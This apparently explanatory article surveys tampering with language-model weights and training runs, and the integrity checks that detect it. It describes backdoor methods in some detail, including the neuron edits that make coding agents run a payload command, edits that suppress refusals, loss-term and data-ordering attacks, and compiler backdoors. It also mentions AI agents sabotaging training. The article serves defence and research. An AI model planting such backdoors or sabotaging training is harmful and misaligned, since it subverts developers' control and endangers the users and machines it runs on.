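# Tampering with AI model weights during development, and the integrity checks that detect it

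## Model weights, their copies and what integrity means

A large language model consists mainly of *weights*, or parameters, which are numbers the model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture and code, they determine what it outputs. Large models have billions of weights, and the largest have trillions. People don't write these numbers by hand and can't review them the way a programmer reviews source code, so someone who alters them can change how the model behaves without leaving anything a reviewer would recognise as an edit.

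Tampering with weights during development means changing them without authorization, either by editing the stored numbers or by interfering with the training run that produces them. Developers use integrity checks to detect tampering. A model under development exists in many copies, and what a check can establish depends on which copy it covers and who is authorized to change that copy.

### The training step and the checkpoint

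At each step of training, the program runs a batch of text through the model (the forward pass) and computes the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicted that text. It then works backwards through the model to compute the *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight were increased. An *optimizer* then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. In the simplest version, a weight w becomes w − ηg, where g is its gradient and η is the learning rate, a small number. Most developers of language models instead use an optimizer from the Adam family, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set how far the weight moves. Engineers call these averages the *optimizer state*.

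A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run, often with the optimizer state, and the full version is much bigger than the weights alone. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, calculate the size for the usual setup, which computes with 16-bit weights but keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy. The 16-bit weights take 2 bytes per parameter, and the master copy and the two Adam averages take another 12, for a total of 14. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the working weights take 64 gigabytes and a full checkpoint takes 448. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same seven-to-one ratio and explains that the extra material is saved because a run that resumes without its optimizer state can show large spikes or noisy updates. The ratio can be lower, as in *FlashOptim* (2026), where Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues compress the optimizer state and report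 checkpoints less than half the usual size.

In the arrangement that *GoCkpt* (2025) describes, each weight is stored twice, as a 16-bit copy used in the forward and backward passes and a 32-bit master copy that the optimizer updates. An integrity check that covers only the 16-bit copy misses the values from which the next update starts. The optimizer state should be checked too, since a change to it affects later weights but leaves the saved weights unchanged.

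A checkpoint is also rarely one file. Training uses many GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic), and each saves its own piece, or shard. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes many different kinds of object spread over many files. Han and colleagues keep recent updates in the memory of the same machine and a neighbouring one, and send full copies to remote storage. Training runs often load these copies. Han and colleagues cite figures from Meta that show 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, 419 of them unexpected. If each one forced a reload, the run loaded saved state eight or nine times a day, so a checkpoint is an input to training as well as a backup.

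### One model from initialization to the serving machines

Few developers publish every stage of a model's development, from random initial weights to the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 family, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage. The version with 32 billion parameters is a convenient example.

At initialization, a training program fills the weights with random values. The weights contain nothing worth altering yet, so someone who wanted to influence the training that follows would do so through the program, its settings or the source of the random numbers.

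In pre-training, the next stage, Olmo 3 went through 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at about 8 million per step, which makes well over 600,000 updates. The team then did two shorter runs in parallel on selected material, 100 billion tokens each, merged models from this stage, and trained on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. Throughout training, the optimizer writes to the weights. People change them indirectly, through the code, data and settings, but anyone who administers the machines or the checkpoint storage could in principle change them directly. Merging combines existing sets of weights into a new one by arithmetic, without a training step, so a rule that treated every change outside training as tampering would wrongly flag it.

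Post-training turns this base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. For Olmo 3 Think, the stages were supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the trainer rewards the good ones. The work is less regular than pre-training. For the first stage alone, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, then evaluated and merged checkpoints before settling on one. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. Each trial produces more checkpoints, and a person can influence the final weights just by choosing which one goes forward.

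Reinforcement learning adds another channel, because the GPUs that generate answers are often separate from the ones that train and need new weights at short intervals. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a trainer that broadcasts new weights to the generating machines after every optimizer step, while unfinished answers wait in memory. The system in *When Shards Fly* (2026) converts the weights during the transfer. Weights sent this way need not be written to disk, so a check on stored files can miss them. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes direct transfers between GPUs, into an inference library that also handles evaluations, internal use and customer traffic. Customer-facing machines therefore already have software that could apply a live update, and configuration presumably prevents them from doing so.

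After training, a conversion script takes the weights out of the checkpoint and rearranges them into the format that the serving software expects. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes exporting to the Hugging Face format as the offline route from a checkpoint to an inference engine. Developers often add *quantization*, which rounds the weights to a limited set of levels, such as 8-bit integers, to save memory. Whoever runs or edits these scripts controls every number in the output. Some developers use outside conversion services, and *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists these among the collaborations that widen the attack surface.

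The converted files go into a *model registry*, a store of versioned models from which deployment takes its copies. Normally only a release process writes to the registry, after some form of human approval, though the registry's administrators usually can too. Each serving machine then loads the files and copies the weights into GPU memory. Nothing should change the weights after that, but software with enough privileges on the machine can, and so can a hardware fault.

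### What counts as a breach of integrity

Information security traditionally has three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies them to AI. Stealing weights breaches confidentiality. Putting a backdoor into a model breaches integrity, because a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Knocking a data centre offline breaches availability. The paper defines AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. For the weights alone, it is enough to say that they have integrity if they have undergone no unauthorized change.

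This separates four events that people often run together:

- Direct tampering is an unauthorized change to stored or loaded weights that bypasses the approved training process. Swapping the whole model for another one counts.
- Training tampering is an unauthorized change to the code, data, settings or order of a training run. The optimizer then produces the altered weights by its normal procedure.
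- Poisoning of public data takes no access at all. An outsider publishes material and waits for a developer to collect it.
- Theft copies the weights and leaves them as they were, so it breaches confidentiality only, unless the thief also uses the access to write.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case of poisoned public data. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. A check on the weights would have found nothing wrong, because they were exactly the weights that DeepSeek's own process had produced from data it had collected.

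Other authors group these attacks differently, which makes the literature confusing. RAND's *Model Manipulation* puts altering, replacing and stealing a model in one category. OWASP has a category for manipulating parameters, code, configuration or libraries inside the development environment, which covers direct tampering and part of training tampering. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an integrity violation by its result, a system that misperforms in a way that suits the adversary. By that definition, an adversary can violate integrity with a doctored input, without changing any weights.

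The difference also explains why sources seem to disagree about how real the threat is. Banerjee and Aarne hold that integrity attacks already occur in the wild, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) holds that nobody has shown that tampering is feasible in practice. Banerjee and Aarne base their claim on poisoned public data. The report is discussing interference with development itself, and the evidence it cites is that researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Researchers disagree on whether security measures will be enough to prevent such interference.

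Banerjee and Aarne consider direct edits to weights a lesser threat than poisoned training data because edits are easy to spot. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise raises the loss sharply above the values in the training log. But these are crude edits, and the argument doesn't obviously apply to a small change chosen to keep the loss the same. Banerjee and Aarne do worry that someone could replace the whole model with a poisoned one.

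### Cases that strain the definition

NIST's glossary lists more than twenty definitions of *integrity*, and they differ on whether accidental changes count as violations. Many cover only unauthorized or improper change, while an older one, from a Department of Defense standard, also rules out accidental alteration. Suppose an authorized engineer launches a run with the wrong data mixture, and the model comes out worse. Under the narrower definitions, this is a quality problem, not an integrity breach. If the same engineer accidentally overwrote an approved file in the registry, it would be a breach even under those definitions, because nobody authorized that change. A check can show that the file differs from the approved one, but establishing intent takes an investigation.

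An approved fine-tune with an undisclosed aim is a harder case. Suppose an engineer gets permission to improve a model's answers on tax questions, but uses data that also teach it to favour one firm's products. The logs are in order and the final file carries a valid approval. The change is still unauthorized, because the approval covered only the stated purpose. Comparing files will not reveal it, so somebody has to examine the data or the model's behaviour. If the person with the hidden aim also grants approvals, it is unclear whether "unauthorized" still applies. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for roughly this reason, since they can often override security controls and can present unusual access as a business need. The word "secret" in their definition covers such a case better than "unauthorized" does.

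Quantization can change nearly every number in a file, but it is not considered tampering. This fits one definition in NIST's glossary, under which information keeps its integrity if people modify it only in a specified and authorized manner. Another definition requires that received data be unaltered, so every converted model fails it. The developer needs a new *trusted reference* for each format (a copy, hash or recorded output of the approved model, kept where a tamperer cannot change it) and evidence that the conversion did what it was supposed to do and nothing more. Checking integrity is harder during training because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights change so often that no stable reference exists.

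A service can also misbehave with its weights intact. Operators commonly give a deployed model a *system prompt*, standing instructions that accompany the user's input. If someone alters those instructions, the model behaves differently even though its weights pass every check. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious system prompt could even contain the trigger for a backdoor. Such tampering violates what NIST calls *system integrity*, which means that a system performs its intended function free from unauthorized manipulation. Intact weights are necessary for system integrity but not sufficient. OWASP lists system prompts among the assets a developer has to protect.

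### Who tampers, and to what end

An *insider*, such as a researcher, administrator or executive, already has legitimate access to the development environment. They may have a grievance or an ideological motive, or have been recruited by a foreign party. An *intruder* is an outsider who gains access, for example with stolen credentials. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, and a state can either break in or recruit an insider.

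An AI agent with engineering access is also an insider, because it can edit code, start jobs and move files under permissions that the developer gave it. It might tamper because training left it with goals its developer did not intend, or because a person directs it to. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists sabotaging the training of next-generation models among the possible harms from AI that companies use internally, and also treats such AI as increasing the threat from human insiders.

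The purpose of tampering affects how easy it is to detect. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish *sabotage*, which makes a model worse (for example, less capable or more expensive to run), from *subversion*, which makes it serve someone else. They expect performance monitoring and benchmarks to catch sabotage fairly easily. A mild form of subversion is a constant political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. Backdoors can lie dormant through all of testing. Banerjee and Aarne regard what they call secret loyalties, where a model works for an attacker across many situations and needs no trigger, as the most severe long-term threat. The attack may be technically the same as for a backdoor, but the model is more capable.

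OWASP uses "sabotage" in another sense, for poisoning that spoils a model's results on regular inputs, as opposed to a backdoor that specific inputs trigger. A model with a constant political slant is therefore sabotage for OWASP and subversion for Banerjee and Aarne. Banerjee and Aarne's definition is more useful for thinking about motive, but it can be hard to apply because a drop in benchmark scores looks much the same whether a saboteur or an accidental bug caused it.

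## Changing stored weights directly

Someone who can write to a checkpoint or a file in the model registry can change a model without interfering with the training run. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft names a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get that access. They can then damage the weights indiscriminately, replace the whole file with another model, or alter a few numbers to plant one specific behaviour. Ordinary testing usually detects indiscriminate damage but can easily miss the other two changes.

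### Crude damage

To slow a developer down, a tamperer can ruin a model by setting many of its weights to zero or adding random noise to them. Banerjee and Aarne think such sabotage is unlikely for now, but they expect states to sabotage AI once it becomes central to weapons, as states have historically done to weapons programmes and critical infrastructure.

The zeros and the jump in loss that reveal this damage also help with the repair. Developers save checkpoints throughout a run and record each one's *validation loss*, the loss on text kept out of training. If the loss jumps between two checkpoints, the developer knows roughly when the damage happened and can go back to the earlier one. The developer then loses the training done since that checkpoint and the time it takes to work out what went wrong.

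The comparison works only if the attacker couldn't also edit the loss log and the damage is large relative to the normal fluctuations in loss. Zeros aren't always a sign of tampering, since developers sometimes prune a model (set its less useful weights to zero) to make it cheaper to run. Someone also has to run the damaged file, so if the change comes after the last evaluation, users may be the first to notice.

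### Replacing the whole file

A more patient attacker trains a modified copy of the model elsewhere, tests it for as long as they like, and then overwrites the approved file with it, which requires write access only once. The copy can have any behaviour that training can instil, including a constant bias or a secret loyalty. Editing a handful of weights is probably not enough to produce either of these.

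Making such a copy costs little when the original is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, the trigger caused it to disclose a project's credentials. The dataset and the GPU suggest that they fine-tuned a copy rather than editing individual weights. The article is evidence that the backdoor can work, but it gives no success rate.

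Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, got a similar result with ten poisoned training examples. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, her model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada worked with five open-weight models with different architectures and also found it simple to make a model insert malicious code into chosen projects.

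These experiments show that the modification is easy, but none of them involved getting the modified copy into a developer's registry. For a proprietary model, the attacker would also have to steal the weights first or do the training on the developer's own machines. Access is therefore the main obstacle, although training a very large model also takes much more than one rented GPU.

Unlike crude damage, swapping in a full fine-tune may leave the loss and benchmark scores close to the original's. But it changes weights throughout the model, so the file differs from the approved copy almost everywhere. Without that copy, an investigator would see what looks like a normal fine-tune, which wouldn't seem odd in a registry full of them. Storage and network logs could help reveal the swap, because the attacker has to move a lot of data.

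Swapping weights in the middle of a training run is harder than swapping a finished model in the registry. If the attacker replaces only the 16-bit copy, the optimizer will probably compute its next update from the untouched 32-bit master copy, and the swapped weights will disappear after one step. The attacker would have to replace the master copy too, and unless they also replaced the optimizer state, it would still hold averages from the original model. A finished model has no master copy that would undo the swap. To guard against swaps, Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints and verifying where they came from at each stage.

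### A change that no test case reaches

A very small model shows how an edit can get through testing. Take a linear classifier with three input features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and weights (2, −1, 0). Its score is

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃,

and it answers "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" otherwise. Suppose that x₃ is 0 in every test case. A tamperer changes the third weight from 0 to −5, so the score becomes

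s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 5x₃.

In every test case the new term is −5 × 0 = 0, so the classifier's scores, and therefore its accuracy and confidence, are unchanged. But for the input (1, 1, 1), the score changes from 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 to 2 − 1 − 5 = −4. This changes the answer from "yes" to "no", so the third feature now works as a trigger.

A million more test cases with x₃ = 0 wouldn't help. A single case with x₃ = 1 could expose the change, but the tester would need a reason to try it. Trying it is easy when there are only three features, but a language model's trigger could be any string of text, and nobody can test every string.

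Test accuracy measures how a model behaves on the inputs someone chose to test, not whether anyone changed its weights, so it is not an integrity check. Microsoft and NVIDIA make the same point in guidance quoted by Help Net Security: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Comparing the classifier's weights with a trusted copy would reveal the edit immediately, but without that copy, the weights (2, −1, −5) don't look suspicious.

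Further training wouldn't necessarily repair the classifier either. The gradient for the third weight is the rate at which the loss changes with the score, multiplied by x₃. If x₃ is also 0 in all the training data, the gradient is always 0, and plain gradient descent leaves the weight at −5. Some optimizers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would gradually erase the edit.

Few parts of a large model are completely inactive on ordinary input, so an edit that adds a hidden behaviour normally changes ordinary outputs at least a little. Researchers who study these edits therefore measure both how often the hidden behaviour appears when it should and how much the model's other behaviour changes.

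### From image classifiers to language models

For several years, researchers planted backdoors mainly by poisoning the training data or code. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) showed that an attacker could instead alter a finished model's weights by hand. The intended victim is a customer who pays another company to train a model, or who downloads one.

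The experiments used four standard sets of images (handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects, and faces of public figures) and four network architectures. The trigger was a small visual pattern, such as a checkerboard four pixels wide in the corner of the image. The attack succeeded if the model assigned an image with the pattern to the attacker's chosen class. This happened for at least 96% of test images with the trigger in every model, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 3%. The attack required only a few samples of similar data, not the original training set.

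Hong and colleagues also described a trade-off for the attacker. If the changes to the weights are small, the victim may erase the backdoor by fine-tuning the model or adding some noise. If the changes are large, the victim may spot unusual values in the distribution of the weights. The researchers designed their edits to avoid both problems and argued that no defence will be complete, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. This argument is not a proof, and it concerns defenders who have to judge a suspicious model on its own, since a defender with a trusted copy to compare it with can detect any edit.

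In 2023, a company called Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion parameters, to state one particular falsehood, and uploaded the result to the public model hub Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The company did this as a public demonstration, and the false statement was harmless compared with what an edited agent that runs commands could do.

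### The Lazarus experiments

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) made targeted edits to models that work as agents. An agent writes commands, surrounding software runs them, and the model reads the results before continuing. Whoever controls what the model writes therefore controls what happens on the machine, within the agent's permissions. The attack, called Lazarus, changes fewer than ten *neurons*, small units inside the network that each have their own weights. Much like the third weight of the toy classifier, these neurons are dormant, meaning that the model's ordinary predictions hardly depend on them. When the trigger appears, the edited neurons push the model to write a fixed piece of text, the payload.

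The number of edited neurons limits the length of the payload, but a short command is enough to download and run a longer program. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase in the user's request or something that appears later in a tool's output. Nothing else in the model's files or the software that runs it has to change.

The experiments covered three open-weight models: Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. The payload was a harmless command that prints a fixed string. The team recorded agents working on programming and command-line tasks, used some of the recordings to fit the edit, and tested it on others. These are the results for two of the models when the trigger appeared during the task:

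| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Success with trigger | Payload without trigger | Change in ordinary outputs (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | none observed | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | none observed | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | none observed | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | none observed | 0.0024 |

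The paper's summary calls Qwen and Gemma "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with the lower success rates for Qwen here. Those lower rates may not make Qwen much safer, though, since an attacker might need the command to run only once.

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over ordinary text. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the original model gives token t the probability p(t) and the edited model gives it q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)). It is 0 when the two models agree exactly. By a standard inequality, the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others is at most the square root of half the divergence. The average shift is therefore at most about 3.3 percentage points for a divergence of 0.0022, and at most about 9.5 for 0.0180.

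A simpler version of the edit on Nemotron had an average divergence of 2.8, more than a thousand times that of the refined version. A developer who compared its outputs with the original model's would have seen the difference straight away.

A result of "none observed" does not rule out accidental firing. The Nemotron test used 2,169 recordings without the trigger. Even if the payload appeared in none of them, the true rate of accidental firing could be as high as about 0.14% (with 95% confidence, assuming the recordings were independent). A rate a hundred times lower would still produce about 14 stray commands in a million sessions. Stray commands in deployment are therefore one trace that such an edit could leave, if someone logs and reads the agent's commands.

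A developer would probably not have suspected tampering from ordinary benchmark scores. Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with two edited versions, without the trigger. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the original solved 61.7% of problems on a single attempt, and the edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On AIME 2026, the original solved 65.8%, and the edited versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 88 command-line tasks, the original solved 46.6% and both edited versions solved 42.0%. Each model attempted each task once, so the gap is 41 tasks against 37, which chance could easily produce.

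The main weakness of the evidence is that the team fed the models recorded text and checked whether they predicted the whole payload, instead of letting them act freely and counting how many ran it. Zeng and colleagues say that tests in which the models act freely would help establish whether the results carry over to complete attacks. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes at least one live demonstration, in which an edited Nemotron agent was repairing a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns, until the server returned a "connection refused" error, and then told the terminal to download and run an outside script. The demonstration used ten neurons and, as a single case, is little evidence of reliability.

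Results also varied between agent programs, because each uses its own command format. In a separate test, one edit to Qwen produced the correct malicious command in 75% of triggered cases with one program, 26% with another, and 40% with a third whose format had not appeared in the examples. An insider would probably know which program their employer uses and could prepare for it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the central idea of the attack in February 2026, when the researchers assigned it the problem. Zeng and colleagues conclude that coding assistants lower the practical barriers to this kind of attack. If so, write access may soon be a better indicator than expertise of who could carry it out.

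The edit makes large changes to a few groups of weights, whereas normal fine-tuning makes smaller changes throughout the model. The team's detection tools found most of the edited files, even without the originals for comparison.

### A backdoor in a memory component

Another experiment shows why a check has to cover the whole model. Some recent language models have a *gated memory*, a large table of learned values alongside the main network. Each piece of input text determines which entries the model looks up, and a gate controls their influence. The table and the weights that connect it to the main network are part of the model, but developers may distribute the table separately or keep it in cheaper storage. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed only this memory component.

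They began with a tiny model of 14.2 million parameters, trained on an artificial task with five possible answers. The backdoor worked 96.6% of the time with the trigger present and fired on 0.1% of matching inputs without it. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%. Because the model was small, the researchers could also check how the backdoor worked, and they found that it was in the memory component. Success fell to 0.32% or less when they restored the original values that the model looked up, or closed the gates around the trigger. It returned to 96.6% when they copied the altered memory's outputs into a clean model.

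They then tried Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a released model with 176 billion parameters. They changed 32.8 million of them, or 0.019%, and left the memory table itself untouched. The goal was to make the model answer harmful requests that it normally refuses. They prepared one altered model for each of two collections of such requests:

- On HarmBench (115 requests), the altered model gave harmful answers to 47.8% with the trigger and 0.9% without it. The original model's figures were 3.5% and 1.7%.
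- On AdvBench (50 requests), the altered model gave harmful answers to 64.0% with the trigger and none without it. The original gave none either way.

A language model judged the answers, and a person who reviewed all 165 answers to triggered requests disagreed with the model's judgment on only two. The samples are small, so the success rates are uncertain by several percentage points. One of the altered models also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original. As with Lazarus, a difference that small wouldn't make anyone suspect a backdoor.

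In this case, the attackers used training to find the new values, but it is still direct tampering because they did it outside the developer's approved process. The altered weights were in the parts that connect the main network to the memory table, so a hash of either one alone would have matched. Fogel and colleagues tested checking the complete set of files against a signed list, and this check rejected the altered model.

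### How serious direct edits are

The Lazarus results seem to contradict Banerjee and Aarne, who rank direct edits below data poisoning because pruning and noise are easy to detect. Lazarus rests on a different premise, that an attacker can choose an edit that leaves ordinary outputs almost unchanged. The benchmark results support this for the models that Zeng and colleagues tested. So the pruning and noise examples in *AI Integrity* don't justify ranking direct edits low in general.

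A better argument for the ranking is that a direct edit requires permission to write to the file, while an outsider can poison public data without breaking into anything. But Banerjee and Aarne also count poisoning of post-training data as a primary threat, and they say that it mostly takes insider access. A direct edit doesn't look so much harder than that. An attacker who edits weights can also test the result before installing it, whereas one who poisons public data can't be sure that it will survive filtering or have the intended effect.

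Small edits are more limited in what they can do, however. Lazarus makes a model write one prepared piece of text, and BadEngram suppresses refusals. Neither comes close to giving a model a secret loyalty. Someone who wanted to do that would more plausibly swap the whole file, so Banerjee and Aarne's concern about swaps makes sense. The first defence against both kinds of tampering is to compare the file with a trusted reference, which exposes a swap and a seven-neuron edit equally well.

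Help Net Security and ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* both report that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told ITPro that the research warrants preparation but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He objected in particular to the term "sleeper agent", which he considers too cinematic for a supply-chain attack.

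The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no such edit exists, because these edits are designed to pass developers' tests, and a developer who doesn't compare weights with a trusted copy wouldn't find one. It is somewhat better evidence that direct edits aren't common, since an attacker eventually has to use a backdoor to gain from it, and some victims would probably investigate. Attackers may also have easier options, such as stealing a valuable model's weights once they reach them, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that criminals would make much money from tampering.

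The experiments also start after the attacker's hardest step. Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker can already modify the file before deployment. Fogel and colleagues assume that the victim will load the altered model, and don't study how to get it past an integrity check. Together they make a strong case that write access is enough to plant a backdoor that ordinary evaluation would miss. But experiments on downloaded models can't show how hard it is to get that access inside a well-defended developer, or to keep the change from being noticed afterwards, because that depends on the developer's security.

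## Changing the training run instead of the finished weights

If a tamperer overwrites a file in the registry, anyone who compares it with the approved file can detect the change. Tampering with the training run avoids this, because the approved file already contains the change. The developer's program computes and saves the weights, and the developer then hashes and signs the file. (A hash is a short value computed from a file that in practice changes if any bit of the file does, and a signature lets others verify who approved that hash.) Every later copy will match the approved file, but the match proves only that nobody altered the weights after the run produced them.

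A developer can usually undo a direct edit to the weights by restoring an earlier copy. If someone tampered with the training run instead, every checkpoint saved since the change is suspect, and if the change was there from the first step, no clean version of the model ever existed. The evidence is in the run's code, data, settings and records. Repeating part of the training and comparing results won't reveal the tampering if the repeat uses the same altered code, because it will reproduce the tampering.

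Like a full fine-tune, changing the training run can produce broader hidden behaviour than editing a few neurons can, but later stages of training may weaken that behaviour.

### Training code and the loss function

The optimizer lowers whatever number the training code gives it as the loss. Suppose someone alters the code so that it adds a second term, which measures how far the model is from some hidden behaviour. If g is the gradient of the intended loss, h is the gradient of the hidden term and λ sets how much the hidden term counts, the simplest update changes from w − ηg to

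w − η(g + λh).

When the hidden behaviour affects only rare inputs, a large model usually has enough capacity to learn both it and the intended task, so the loss on the intended task is about the same as it would have been without the tampering.

Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov demonstrated this in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021). They called the attack blind because the attacker only contributes code and never sees the training data, the run or the finished model. The code creates poisoned examples during training and automatically balances learning the backdoor against learning the intended task. In image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the backdoor worked on about 99% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on images without it hardly changed. Another model counted the people in a photograph, as intended, but identified them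 instead when the trigger was present.

In these experiments, a review of the dataset would have found no poisoned examples, because they existed only in memory. Someone reading the code could still find the alteration, and the hidden loss term takes extra computation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed comparing the sequence of computations behind the loss with a trusted version.

### Filters, post-training data and rewards

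Developers filter web text before training on it. An insider who weakens a filter can let in poisoned material that an outsider has published, and one who tightens it can keep the model from learning about a subject. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A filter that wrongly passed one document in a million would let through a thousand out of a billion, too few to noticeably change the dataset's size.

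Attackers may need only read access to a company's data filters to tamper with a training run. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which intruders use stolen credentials to work out what a company's filters miss. They then flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filters, without changing anything inside the company.

Insiders matter most in post-training. Most of its data comes from private sources, so an outsider can't just publish a poisoned example and wait for developers to collect it. User feedback is an exception, since a group of users could reward bad answers with "thumbs up" ratings. An insider can also study the filters and write examples to get past them. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because developers expect strangers to poison the web but may underestimate the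 risk from their own staff. They offer no measurements of company practice, but their view is plausible.

The simplest poisoned examples contain the trigger in plain text, where a reviewer can find it. Banerjee and Aarne describe two newer methods that can escape detection even if a reviewer reads every example. In *Phantom Transfer*, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. Work on inductive backdoors showed that a model can learn a backdoor by generalising from data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

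Reinforcement learning can teach a model unwanted behaviour without any example of it. If someone changes the reward code so that answers favouring one company's products score slightly higher, the model will tend to learn to give such answers. To detect this, a reviewer would have to look at the reward code or the model's answers. OWASP lists reward functions and human feedback among the things that need version control and restricted access.

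### Batch order, seeds and settings

An attacker can influence a model by reordering its training examples, without altering any of them. For example, a model might have one weight w, which starts at 0, and two training examples with target values 1 and −1. If the loss on each is ½(w − y)², where y is the target, then with a learning rate of 0.5 each update moves w halfway to y. Training on 1 and then −1 takes w to 0.5 and then to −0.25, while the opposite order takes it to −0.5 and then to 0.25.

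Ilia Shumailov and colleagues turned this into an attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the family of training methods that update the weights on one small batch at a time. They found that a single badly ordered pass through the data could slow learning or undo all earlier progress. They could also plant a backdoor with ordinary examples, by choosing batches whose gradients resembled those that poisoned examples would have produced.

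Their experiments used standard image and text benchmarks with small models. A random batch as large as Olmo 3's is close to the average of the whole dataset, but an attacker wouldn't choose batches at random, so it is an open question how much influence ordering gives over a large language model. If the developer recorded how the program shuffled the data, someone can detect reordering by regenerating the intended order and comparing it with the one used.

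Shuffling normally starts from a random seed, a number that also determines the initial weights. An insider could run one stage with many seeds and submit the result they prefer. If a model's scores vary from seed to seed in a bell curve, the worst of 20 runs is on average about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. This is a weak form of tampering, and it takes a lot of compute for long stages, but it's hard to distinguish from the trial and error of normal post-training.

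The other settings of a run, its hyperparameters, have more obvious effects. Too high a learning rate makes training unstable, and too low a rate wastes computing time. How often a run samples each data source affects what the model learns. These values are usually in a short configuration file that anyone on the team can read, so the attacker relies on colleagues accepting a bad value as an honest choice.

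### Resumed checkpoints, libraries and compilers

A run that reloads a checkpoint trains from whatever the file contains. If someone has directly edited the weights in that file, the next checkpoint will be the genuine output of the approved program, but computed from tampered weights. Further training won't necessarily remove the effects of the edit, and a signature on any later checkpoint will cover whatever effects remain.

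Much of the code in a training run comes from outside the company. OWASP points out that components such as data-processing libraries and the training framework run inside the development environment, where a malicious component could reach both the training data and the weights. A team that reviews every change to its own code can still miss a change to an installed library.

Machine learning compilers, which translate a model into efficient instructions for particular hardware, raise a related problem. In *ImpNet* (2022), Tim Clifford, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that a malicious compiler could add a backdoor during this translation. The weights need not change, so checks on the data, the training run and the weight file would find nothing wrong. Strictly, this is tampering with the deployed program after training, but it also relies on trusted software that nobody inspects.

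An official, unmodified compiler can activate a backdoor hidden in a model. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Simin Chen and colleagues built models whose triggers had no effect before compilation and worked every time afterwards. Compilation slightly changes a model's arithmetic, and the researchers designed the models to exploit that difference. They tested six models and three compilers. They also examined 100 popular models from Hugging Face and found triggers of this kind in 31, with no sign that anyone had planted them. Testing a model only before compilation can therefore miss a backdoor in the version customers use.

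### The ByteDance case

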